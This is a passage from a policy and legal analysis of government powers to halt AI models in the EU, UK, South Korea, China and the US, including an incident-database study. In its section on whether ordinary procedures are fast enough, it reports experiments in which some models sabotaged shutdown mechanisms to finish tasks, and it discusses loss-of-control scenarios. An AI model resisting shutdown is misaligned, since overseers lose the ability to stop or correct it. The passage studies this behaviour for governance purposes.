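The law sets only the ten working days. The AI Office chose the other periods, so most of the delay comes from collecting evidence, and a larger technical staff could shorten it.

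The Commission could also move much faster. If the panel had already reproduced the break-ins, the Commission could skip the information request and the dialogue, which are optional. The product-safety rules let an authority postpone the hearing when a measure is too urgent to wait. The Commission could then order the withdrawal on 2 March, provided it gave the company a hearing as soon as possible afterwards and promptly reviewed the decision.

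An uncooperative company would cause a different delay, because the Commission cannot itself switch off the model. It can fine the company, but only after sending its preliminary findings and hearing the reply. The AI Act also has no clause like the one in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, that expressly lets the Commission order temporary measures while it investigates an apparent breach.

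No public report shows the Commission using Article 93 in its first few months, so these timings remain untested.

### What the EU's courts can do

The company has two months to ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the withdrawal. Because the Act uses the word "request", the Commission might argue that there is no binding decision to annul. This argument would probably fail, since the company risks a large fine if it refuses.

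Suing does not pause the withdrawal. The company must separately ask the court's president to suspend it and show that its case is plausible, that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment, and that its interests outweigh the public's. Lost sales rarely count as irreparable, because they can be compensated later. A small developer that would go bankrupt without the model has a better chance than a large one with other products.

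*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* suggests how the judges might weigh these interests. In December 1998 the EU banned an antibiotic used in animal feed because it might make bacteria resistant to human medicines. Its maker, Pfizer, asked the court to suspend the ban. The court's president refused in June 1999 because public health mattered more than the company's losses. The court upheld the ban in 2002, holding that the EU need not wait until a danger is fully proven but cannot act on a purely hypothetical one. Under that standard, the EU could not act on a general fear of powerful models, but it should be able to act if a model broke into a copy of a hospital's network during a test.

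The General Court's president can suspend a measure within days, even before the Commission has replied, but contested cases take longer. In July 2023 Amazon asked the court to suspend a Digital Services Act duty to publish information about its advertisements. The president did so in September, but the vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed that decision in March 2024, and Amazon lost its main case in November 2025. If the Commission wrongly withdrew a model, the developer could therefore win only after the model had become obsolete. A hearing before the Commission, or one held soon after an urgent order, probably protects the developer better than a lawsuit.

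The courts have more power over fines than over withdrawals. When they review a withdrawal, they decide whether it was lawful and generally give the Commission some deference on technical questions. Under Article 101, they can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine based on their own judgment of the right amount.

### Britain's proposed kill switch

Britain has no equivalent of Article 93. In 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed an amendment adding a stop power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates British rules for protecting essential computer networks. He worked on it with a campaign group that supports stricter AI regulation, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs from several parties backed it.

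The text is in the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It would have allowed regulations to give the Secretary of State, the responsible senior minister, "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems they run. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- an important network or information system has been compromised
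- an AI system made available through a data centre caused or contributed to this
- the compromise poses a "catastrophic risk"

The clause defines a catastrophic risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life. It does not set a number of deaths or an amount of damage.

Suppose AI agents running in a data centre near London start disabling hospital appointment systems across England. The minister could order the operator to stop the agents or to shut down the whole building. Shutting down the building might also cut off a bank or another hospital that keeps its records there. The clause does not expressly require the minister to choose the narrower order, although general public law would favour it.

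The clause would not apply if a chatbot gave someone instructions for making a virus, because nobody would have compromised a network. It would probably also not apply to a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. The clause covers AI systems available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom, and the agents in such a test are not available to the public.

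Its most useful part would require data-centre operators to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. After a shutdown, they would have to report the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before reopening. The minister would have to give Parliament reasons within seven days and try to arrange a debate.

The right to go to the High Court applies when ministers use follow-up powers, such as closing premises, against an operator they suspect of breaking the preparation rules. The court could then change or cancel the requirements and order compensation. The clause does not give operators this right against the original shutdown order. They could still seek ordinary judicial review of that order, but the court would mainly consider whether it was lawful, and a finding that it was unlawful would not by itself entitle them to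 damages.

### What happened to the amendment

Computer Weekly reported on the proposal in May. In a debate on 2 June, Sobel said that two kinds of national emergency need long-term planning, one involving climate and nature and the other AI and data centres, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). MPs debated his clause with many others on 16 June, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill then went to the House of Lords without his clause.

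In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tried again with a similar amendment, which he called a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea on 11 September. A spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue* (2026). Officials said they were considering whether the most serious risks needed further, targeted measures.

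The government's argument is strong for a model that runs in an American data centre or that anyone can download. It is much weaker for the agents near London, because shutting them down would stop the attack on the hospitals even if the same model kept running abroad.

Government amendments in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would let a minister order an organisation that provides an essential service to stop using a supplier's product if it could endanger national security. The minister could use this power to make hospitals disconnect an AI model, but the model would keep running for other customers. The order would have to be necessary and proportionate. The minister would normally consult the organisation and the supplier first but could, on national-security grounds, skip the consultation, withhold reasons and impose secrecy.

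Regulations would determine which organisations could receive such orders, and both Houses of Parliament would normally approve those regulations beforehand. In an urgent case, the regulations could take effect immediately but would lapse after 28 days without that approval. Longer parliamentary breaks do not count towards the 28 days, so a summer recess could add weeks. Lapsing would not undo what ministers had already done under the regulations, and ministers could make new ones.

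Clement-Jones proposed an appeal to the Upper Tribunal, which would decide for itself whether the minister was right. The appeal would cover penalties and findings that an organisation had disobeyed an order, but not the order itself. MPs had also worried about secrecy under the bill's existing powers. In February the government told them it would normally lay copies of its security directions before Parliament, with exceptions for national security, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

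Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the UK government added an amendment on investigating AI-related cyber incidents and preventing repeats. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Inspection could help ministers find a dangerous system, but they would still need a separate power to stop it.

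### Britain's general emergency law

Part 2 of the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers some power to direct an emergency shutdown, though Clement-Jones argued that they "currently lack clear statutory power" to do so. The Act lets the government make temporary emergency regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could. The King normally makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would cause serious delay.

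The Act applies when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to the country's security. The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen. The regulations must be necessary and proportionate, and they must be needed urgently because existing law may be too slow or too weak.

The attack on the hospital appointment systems could qualify, because the Act lists disruption of health services among the threats to human welfare. A minister could make regulations the same day requiring the data centre to disconnect the agents. A test showing that a model could help someone make a virus would be a harder case, because the minister would have to believe that an emergency was about to occur. If the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill becomes law, the minister would also have to consider whether the new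 law's powers were sufficient.

The 2004 Act has stricter time limits than Sobel's clause. Emergency regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even approved regulations lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. The regulations cannot amend the Human Rights Act, and courts can set them aside. Ministers must also consider the need for the High Court to keep hearing cases about the regulations. The government can therefore use this general emergency law to halt a model without suspending anyone's rights.

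Ministers did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they relied on public-health law and a new Act. They might hesitate again over a single data centre, because the announcement could cause alarm and Parliament would have to meet quickly. A narrower power would avoid this, which is the best argument for a clause like Sobel's.

### South Korea's emergency shutdown

Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, in force since December 2020, provides a shutdown power over AI and other "intelligent information" services. The head of any central government agency may ask a developer or provider to stop a service when necessary to prevent urgent harm to a person's life or body. The company must comply unless it has a legitimate reason to refuse.

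This trigger is much easier to meet than those in the American bills, because danger to one person may be enough. An agency could therefore use Article 60 against a medical chatbot that recommended a fatal dose, but not against a system that was only emptying bank accounts. The article also leaves out most of the procedure, including what evidence the agency needs, how long the stop lasts and what the company must do to restart the service. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none that fully explained when a stopped system may resume.

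Article 60 does not create its own appeal, so a company would use ordinary administrative law, which normally gives it 90 days to ask a court to cancel an official decision. The stop would continue during the case unless the judge suspended it to prevent harm that would be difficult to repair, and the judge could refuse if a suspension would seriously damage the public interest. As in Europe, the company might first have to show that a "request" is a decision it can challenge. The duty to comply should help show this, but a company that simply agreed to stop would have a weaker case.

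South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to stop or correct certain breaches. The maximum fine for disobeying the order is 30 million won, about $20,000, which a frontier developer could easily afford.

### China's four phases

China includes AI accidents in its general system for handling disasters. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026). The Emergency Response Law divides disaster management into four phases, which a national standards committee applied to generative AI in guidelines issued in September 2025.

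In the first phase, prevention and preparedness, a provider plans for incidents. During monitoring and early warning, it watches for signs of trouble, preferably with automated checks on what users ask and what the model answers. Response and rescue begins when an incident occurs. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, so a provider can match its reaction to the danger. During recovery and reconstruction, the provider restores the service and assesses how well it responded.

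These guidelines cover how companies should prepare, but officials' power to stop a service comes from other laws. Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, regulators can suspend a public service if the provider refuses to correct a breach or the breach is serious. The Emergency Response Law lets local authorities halt business activities that could make certain disasters worse. The Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities restrict communications across a region during a major security incident, with the State Council's approval. None of these powers requires a formal state of emergency, which China's constitution treats separately.

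Zhang and colleagues consider the early phases underdeveloped for catastrophic risks, because existing rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want developers to test for dangerous capabilities and decide in advance how to respond if a model crosses a set threshold. They compare this to building codes for fire resistance, which prevent fires, rather than fire escapes, which limit the harm once a fire has started.

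China's Emergency Response Law requires officials to match their measures to the danger, choose the option that best protects people's rights, and end the measures once the danger is under control. A company can ask a higher authority to reconsider an order or challenge it in court, but the order usually stays in force in the meantime. Chinese courts also operate under the leadership of the Communist Party, and a judge is unlikely to overrule senior officials on whether a national emergency justified a shutdown.

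### Speed and safeguards compared

| | Hearing before the stop | When the stop ends | Access to a court |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 93 | At least ten working days, unless too urgent | No fixed date | General Court; no automatic pause |
| UK, Sobel's amendment | None stated | After an incident review and repairs | Judicial review; broader High Court powers over follow-up action |
| UK, Civil Contingencies Act | None stated | Within 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve | Courts can set regulations aside |
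| South Korea, Article 60 | None stated | No fixed date | Administrative court; no automatic pause |
| China, Emergency Response Law | None stated | When the danger is under control | Administrative court; limited independence |

The EU acts more slowly so that the company can answer the evidence, but its urgency exception means the delay need not lead to deaths. A more serious weakness is that a withdrawal has no end date. A company that repaired its model could ask the Commission to lift the withdrawal, but Article 93 sets no deadline for a reply. The FRONTIER Act would require a reply within 14 days.

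South Korea's law allows the quickest response, because one agency can act on a simple trigger, but Article 60 does not explain how a company that receives a request can get its service back. China has the widest choice of tools and the weakest independent check on them. Britain's 2004 Act best controls how long an emergency lasts, because ministers must return to Parliament within days, but it places few limits on what the regulations may contain.

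Borders limit all of these powers. If the Commission withdraws a model from the European market, a criminal in another country can still use it to attack a European hospital over the internet. The Commission might achieve more by requiring the developer to reduce the risk, since a company that has trained a safer version for Europe has little reason to keep selling the dangerous one elsewhere.

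## What rights remain when a model is ordered to stop?

A stop order restricts rights without suspending them, but those it affects have unequal protection. The developer usually gets a hearing and access to a court, and its engineers keep their freedom to speak, but a hospital that uses the model to schedule operations may have no right to be heard.

### When can the hearing come after the order?

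The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process normally requires the US government to give notice and a hearing before it takes away liberty or property. The leading case on acting before a hearing is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), in which the US Supreme Court upheld federal inspectors' power to shut a dangerous coal mine immediately. Congress had granted that power after a dam of mining waste collapsed at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, in 1972, causing a flood that killed more than 120 people.

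The mining law defined an imminent danger as one that could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm before anyone could fix the fault. Officials had five days to answer a company's request for temporary relief, and an order lapsed after 30 days unless they held a public hearing at or near the mine. A trial judge had blocked the power to issue these orders, partly because appeals had overturned three against one company. The Supreme Court said those reversals showed the appeals worked, though a pattern of arbitrary orders might be a different case.

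The mining law's definition of "imminent" would suit AI models too. If engineers need two days to close a gap, an official could skip the hearing only when someone might well be hurt in that time. The FRONTIER Act defines the word more loosely and gives the Secretary 14 days to answer a request to lift an order, so it would be somewhat harder to defend.

Under *Mathews*, a court weighs the developer's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's interest. Suppose testers get a model to disable a copy of a water plant's controls in all ten attempts. A mistake is unlikely and the danger is great, so the hearing can follow the order. If officials instead infer the danger from a benchmark score, they might learn in an hour with the developer's engineers that the score came from a version the company never released. The hearing should then come before the order, unless the harm could occur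 within hours.

American courts disagree about how much proof of urgency the government needs. In August 2026, a Chinese maker of laser sensors won *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) in the D.C. Circuit. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explains that the Pentagon must give a company the unclassified basis for proposing to designate it a Chinese military company. Nine days later, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the same rule to the Pentagon's section 3252 designation of Anthropic. Judge Lin held that a general appeal to national security did not justify skipping prior notice.

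In September, a different panel of the D.C. Circuit accepted after-the-fact notice of Anthropic's other designation. Hegseth had formally found an "urgent national security interest", according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, but the Pentagon then allowed 180 days to remove Claude. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief that it had received the 3 March determination only on 19 March.

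If judges accept an official's claim of urgency without testing it, the right to a prior hearing offers little protection. The D.C. Circuit would also hear appeals of final orders under the FRONTIER Act, so its view may matter more than Lin's.

### Is a model speech?

The First Amendment could entitle a developer to see a judge sooner than due process does, but only if stopping a model restricts speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a language model's output is speech.

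Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to treat the parts of a model differently. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them partly for each other to read, but probably not weights, which are instructions to a machine. The text a model produces is probably protected as the speech of the person using it. Readers have rights too, and in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by post.

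A federal judge in Florida was more cautious in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had used a chatbot. She was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company assert its users' First Amendment rights.

An order that blocks speech in advance is a prior restraint, which courts presume unlawful. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema manager had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the censorship scheme lacked safeguards. The censors should have had to go to court themselves and prove that the law did not protect the film. They should have been able to block it only briefly before a judge ruled, and the ruling should have had to come promptly. In 1971 the Court set time limits for customs seizures of allegedly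 obscene material. The government had to start a court case within 14 days and finish it within another 60.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would probably fail this test, because a judge might not see the evidence for 45 days. Its exception for certain constitutional claims would not solve the problem, since *Freedman* requires the government to start the case. Congress could fix the section by requiring the Commerce Department to apply to a judge within 14 days of a provisional order.

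Whether *Freedman* applies depends on the reason for the order. An order to disconnect agents that break into computers concerns what the software does, and courts have often upheld rules on code for that reason. Mark and Scher note that rules unrelated to the content of speech do not need *Freedman*'s safeguards.

An order to block instructions for making a virus concerns content, so the government would need a compelling interest and a narrow order. Mark and Scher think the government could meet that test. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban people from teaching designated terrorist groups even how to resolve disputes peacefully. The comparison is imperfect, because a public model also serves students and vaccine researchers. A filter on weapon instructions would still be much easier to defend than a shutdown of the whole model,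 which would also end millions of harmless conversations.

### Who pays if the order was a mistake?

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. If it seized a developer's servers for its own work, it would owe compensation. A temporary halt only regulates how the company uses its property, so courts would usually apply the test from *Penn Central* (1978), which considers the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably expect when investing, and the character of the government's action.

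Suppose a model worth $20 billion earns $4 million in profit a day, and the government halts it for 45 days:

45 × $4 million = $180 million, or 0.9 percent of the model's value.

A claim for that loss would almost certainly fail. In 2002 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. In *Hodel*, the Court held that merely enacting a mining law did not take anyone's property, because owners could still make economically viable use of their land.

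A permanent order to delete a model's weights would give the developer a stronger claim to compensation. Mark and Scher do not analyse takings, but they warn that a developer's investment in a model could entitle the developer to compensation. But governments have long destroyed dangerous property without paying for it, and no court has decided which rule would apply to a model.

A judge can set aside an unlawful order, but the company usually cannot recover its lost sales, because the federal government is immune from most damages claims over discretionary decisions. Congress could compensate companies when an order had no reasonable basis. It should probably not do so for every order that turns out to be mistaken, because officials might then hesitate to act on incomplete evidence.

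### What would Europe's courts protect?

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, though not very strongly. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the Court of Justice upheld a rule that made a broadcaster with exclusive football rights share short extracts and charge no more than the cost of providing access. The Court held that public authorities may intervene in business in many ways in the general interest. A developer challenging an order to stop a model would therefore mainly have to argue that the order was disproportionate.

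The Charter's right to property covers a company's code and trade secrets but not its expected future sales. The EU must pay fair compensation if it takes property, but generally not if it only controls how the owner uses it. Owners may get no compensation even when officials order them to destroy their property. British authorities made fish farmers destroy stock to control disease, and the Court of Justice held in *Booker Aquaculture* (2003) that EU law did not entitle the farmers to payment. A developer could also sue the EU for damages, but it would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of its rights, and an honest mistake on difficult evidence would rarely qualify.

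The right to effective judicial protection would help a developer more, as *Kadi* (C-402/05 P) shows. In October 2001 a United Nations committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets without anyone showing him the evidence.

In 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him. The judges accepted that the EU could not warn him beforehand, because he might have moved his money. But they held that the EU should have given him its reasons with the decision or as soon as possible afterwards. Without those reasons, he could not defend himself and the judges could not properly review the decision. They also found that the EU had breached his right to property by giving him no chance to put his case.

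The Court left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The Commission then sent Kadi a summary of its reasons and kept him on the list. In a second judgment in 2013, the Court of Justice held that the EU had to substantiate at least one of those reasons and had not done so. Officials could keep evidence from Kadi for security reasons, but the judges had to decide without any evidence that officials would not show them.

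Under *Kadi*, the Commission could withdraw a dangerous model before hearing the developer, but it would have to explain the danger promptly and support its explanation in court. But Kadi waited almost seven years for the first judgment, far longer than a frontier model is likely to stay competitive.

### What if the evidence is secret?

Officials sometimes have good reasons to withhold evidence. It may come from an informant in a criminal group that uses the model, or describe an attack that others could copy. Courts have several ways to handle such material:

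- The government gives the company a summary that leaves out sources and sensitive details.
- The judge reads the full evidence in private.
- The court holds a closed hearing, where a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate represents the absent party. Britain uses this method.
- The party's own lawyers see the evidence after a security check but may not tell their client what it contains. American courts have used this method for detainees at Guantánamo Bay.

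When a judge reviews secret evidence without the other side present, the judge hears only the government's account of it. A special advocate can challenge that account, but after seeing the secret material generally needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the client. To limit this problem, the House of Lords held in *AF (No 3)* (2009) that people under anti-terrorism restrictions had to know enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. In 2011 most of Britain's special advocates still told the government that closed hearings were inherently unfair.

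Such restrictions are particularly risky in a technical dispute. A special advocate who could not consult Anthropic's engineers might have missed the Pentagon's mistake about how Claude works.

Engineers with security clearance could solve much of this problem. According to the California court's order, Anthropic already held a Top Secret facility clearance, which a Pentagon agency had granted after 18 months of vetting. Secrecy turned out to be unnecessary in that case, because the government filed its entire record publicly.

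A developer also needs to know what is wrong with its model in order to repair it. Officials can hide an informant's name and still give the company the prompt that defeats its safeguards. If they withhold the prompt too, they should have to explain to a judge how they expect the company to fix the fault.

### What can employees do?

A stop order does not by itself forbid employees to talk about it. If the government added a gag order, courts would treat it as a prior restraint. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed one only to prevent "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on hydrogen-bomb design, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Even if a court let the government stop an engineer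 from publishing a working attack on water plants, she should remain free to argue that the order was a mistake.

Employees who wilfully defy an order under section 8 could go to prison. Someone might therefore be tried for ignoring a provisional order that no judge had reviewed. A possible defence comes from *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), in which the Supreme Court held that when an official decision plays a critical part in a criminal case, the defendant must have had some meaningful chance to have it reviewed.

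### Who speaks for the hospitals?

American courts offer little to people whom an order harms only indirectly. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government decided that a nursing home no longer qualified for public health funding. The residents wanted a hearing because they might have to move. The Supreme Court held that they had no constitutional right to one, because the government had acted against the home and affected them only indirectly. A hospital that lost its scheduling model would probably have no constitutional right to a hearing either. It could try to sue under general administrative law, but section 8 provides a hearing and a court challenge only for the developer.

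European law has a similar gap. Under the *Plaumann* test of 1963, a customer can normally challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if the decision affects the customer in a way that sets it apart from everyone else, so being one of many users is not enough. The hospital could ask to intervene if the developer sued, but it would have no case to join if the developer accepted the order.

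The effects of the Anthropic dispute extend beyond the company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that federal contractors relying on Claude face legal risk and disruption, although nobody has accused them of anything. Trade associations and AI workers submitted arguments in the California case, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Such submissions can inform a judge, but they do not give outsiders a right to call witnesses or appeal.

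Perez argues that a law on stopping AI should specify whose knowledge counts. A hospital knows which operations it would have to cancel without the model, but the developer and the Commerce Department probably do not. The mining law, as published on the US government's GovInfo site, requires officials to notify "other interested persons" at least five days before a review hearing. An AI law could also require such notice and let essential users submit evidence of the harm a stop would cause. In an emergency, the notice could accompany the order and explain what will stop, when, and how customers can retrieve their records.

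A hospital that relies on a model needs a backup more than a hearing on the stop order, because the model can become unavailable with almost no warning, as Fable did. A statute could require developers to keep an older, safer model ready for essential services, or let users who do not need the dangerous function continue using the restricted model. EU law already requires banks to plan how they would replace technology suppliers that support critical functions. Backups cost money and older models have faults, so this duty makes most sense where an interruption could endanger people.

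Congress could also give essential users standing, the right to bring a case. To keep thousands of customers from reopening the whole dispute, it could let these users ask a judge to narrow an order or delay part of it, but not to cancel it.

### People excluded by nationality

An order can cut off foreign nationals' access to a model while leaving everyone else's intact. Noncitizens in the United States have due process rights, but courts give the federal government wide latitude to treat them differently from citizens.

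That latitude has limits. In *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that barred noncitizens from most federal civil-service jobs. The agency behind the rule had defended it partly on foreign-policy grounds, which were outside the agency's responsibilities. The Commerce Department could answer that controlling foreign access to technology is part of its job, so an engineer excluded by an order like the one of June 2026 would do better to argue that nationality had nothing to do with the danger.

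American export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens. Anthropic said the June directive covered "any foreign national", so it is unclear whether the directive included permanent residents. A statute could require the government to publish its reason for any restriction based on nationality. The Commerce Department can already license a particular foreign employee's access to controlled technology, and the statute could require it to decide such applications within days.

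People outside the United States have even less protection. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. European law gave Kadi more protection. Although he was a Saudi citizen, he could challenge the EU's decision because it had frozen his assets.

### An order that would probably survive

Suppose Congress has passed a law like section 8. Government testers find that a public model can take over the chlorine pumps in water plants, and they repeat the attack ten times on copies of the equipment. Someone has already posted the method online. The Secretary orders the developer to immediately cut the model's access to industrial control systems for 14 days. The same day, she gives the company her reasons and the test logs, tells it which repair would end the order, and asks a judge to confirm the order. Hospitals can still use the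 model for scheduling.

*Hodel* supports acting before a hearing, because the danger is urgent and the company can answer the evidence immediately. The speech claim is weak, because the order concerns what the model does to machinery, and the Secretary has gone to court as *Freedman* would require. The company would probably get no compensation for losing one function for two weeks. A European court reviewing a similar order would find that the company received prompt reasons, as *Kadi* requires, and that the order restricted its business only to a limited extent.

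The company's best objection might be that a rival's model can do the same things. The government generally does not have to address every danger at once, but Mark and Scher advise regulators to document why they treat one developer differently. It is also unsettled whether a model's commands to a machine count as speech.

### An order that would probably fail

Suppose an official bars all foreign nationals from a model until further notice. He cites secret evidence of a bypass that the company reported to him two months earlier. He gives no reasons and refuses to meet the company. A week before the order, he said publicly that the company deserved to suffer for criticising the government.

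The two-month delay undermines any claim of urgency, so the official should have first given the company notice and the unclassified evidence. His remark suggests retaliation for criticism, which violates the First Amendment whether or not a model counts as speech. Excluding foreigners would do little about a bypass that any American could use. In Europe, his refusal to give reasons would breach the requirements set in *Kadi*.

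The result is less certain in Washington than these defects suggest. The official could sign a finding of urgency and send the company a short explanation the next day, and the D.C. Circuit's September ruling suggests a court might accept this. The company would also have fewer grounds for a challenge if he relied on export law. Even if the company won, it would probably recover none of its lost sales.

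## Can ordinary procedures act fast enough?

Supporters of emergency provisions argue that an AI system could do serious harm within hours, before a court or agency could respond, and that the developer might be unable or unwilling to stop it. They consider it safer to design a power in advance than to leave officials to improvise.

The concern about speed comes mainly from AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser or a payment account. An agent could sell a customer's investments faster than the customer could read the confirmations. Ted Lieu defends his AI Kill Switch Act by arguing that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, Anadolu Agency reported.

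Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, says in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* that no law guarantees that developers of the most powerful models can shut one down if they lose control of it. A company may also hesitate to shut down a model because it loses money every hour the model is offline.

A model might also resist being shut down. Perez cites experiments with thirteen models, some of which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task. Those tests were contrived, and the rate was about 16 percent in a benchmark built from everyday situations.

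Perez makes the fullest case for designing the emergency power beforehand. An agency could order cloud companies and other infrastructure firms to interrupt an AI agent's activity when necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. Each order would state the reasons for it and the conditions under which the agent could resume, and would lapse after a short period unless the agency showed a fresh need. The company could get prompt review of the order.

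Perez calls this emergency legislation, but it would be a stop order under a regulatory statute. The argument from speed therefore supports a fast order, but not the broader powers that come with declaring an emergency.

### Preparing for an emergency

In 2024, proposals for AI emergencies concentrated on finding out about them. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, considered three: a model that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a model's weights, and users who bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They made ten recommendations to the US government, including:

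- regular interviews with employees of AI companies
- a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency
- auditors stationed inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants
- response plans with set triggers, and drills to test them

None of the ten was a new legal power to shut down a model. In the loss-of-control scenario, some employees see the danger coming but don't know whom in government to contact, or whether anyone would take them seriously. A shutdown power would not help an official who never heard from them.

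Stationing outsiders inside the companies has since gained support. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting independent evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI followed. Perez notes that these commitments are voluntary and contractual, so a company could presumably withdraw from them more easily than from a legal duty.

### What has stopped harmful AI systems?

Perez studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, which held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He set aside 80 to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400.

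Using the same instructions and news reports, the models separately classified each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and whether a stop had been possible. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213. The models' answers about what had stopped the system matched in 80 percent of these, but their answers about whether a stop had been possible matched in only 60 percent. Perez settled some disagreements himself and the rest by rules he had fixed beforehand. If no specific rule applied, he chose the answer less favourable to his argument.

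Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents (80 percent). In the other 241, the company or another private institution withdrew it 76 times, an agency or other executive authority stopped it 58 times, and a court did so 41 times. Platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems, and a built-in technical mechanism stopped 32.

Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm, so the 80 percent figure does not mean that a regulator could have prevented four harms in five. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall, and the mall withdrew its robots within days. He classified this as no stop because the collision was already over, even though no official could have issued an order in time to prevent it.

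Among the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have used an available means in 340. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the technology or the legal authority was missing. What was missing depended on the harm:

| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Share that was legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
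| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

For agents and other highly autonomous systems, the technology was missing in 30 cases and the authority in only 5.

These results support the argument from speed less than the headline figure suggests. Authority was mostly missing for harms such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, which often continue for months. An ordinary duty can deal with many of them. For example, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from a person shown in them without consent. For physical harms and autonomous systems, where speed matters most, even a minister with a perfect emergency power would often have found no working off switch, so those cases call for a standing duty to build one.

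### How far can the incident study be trusted?

The database contains only reported incidents. It will rarely include cases in which an engineer shut down a faulty system before it hurt anyone, so the true share of dangerous systems that people stop is probably higher than 20 percent. Half of the incidents date from 2024 or later. Very few resemble the cases that worry supporters of an emergency power, and Perez found only two in which a system resisted being stopped.

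The finding about missing legal authority also depends heavily on how Perez classified harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms. Perez told the models to treat these harms as legal gaps, because the main thing lacking was a duty to remove the content. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases in which authority was missing. Someone who thinks the real problem is that platforms cannot reliably detect deepfakes would classify many of these cases as technical.

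The two models could also make the same mistake. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed, he changed five. He did not plan the breakdown by type of harm in advance, so it is more a lead for further research than a confirmed result. But the difference between physical harms and the others is large enough that modest errors would not remove it.

### Seven binding rules out of forty

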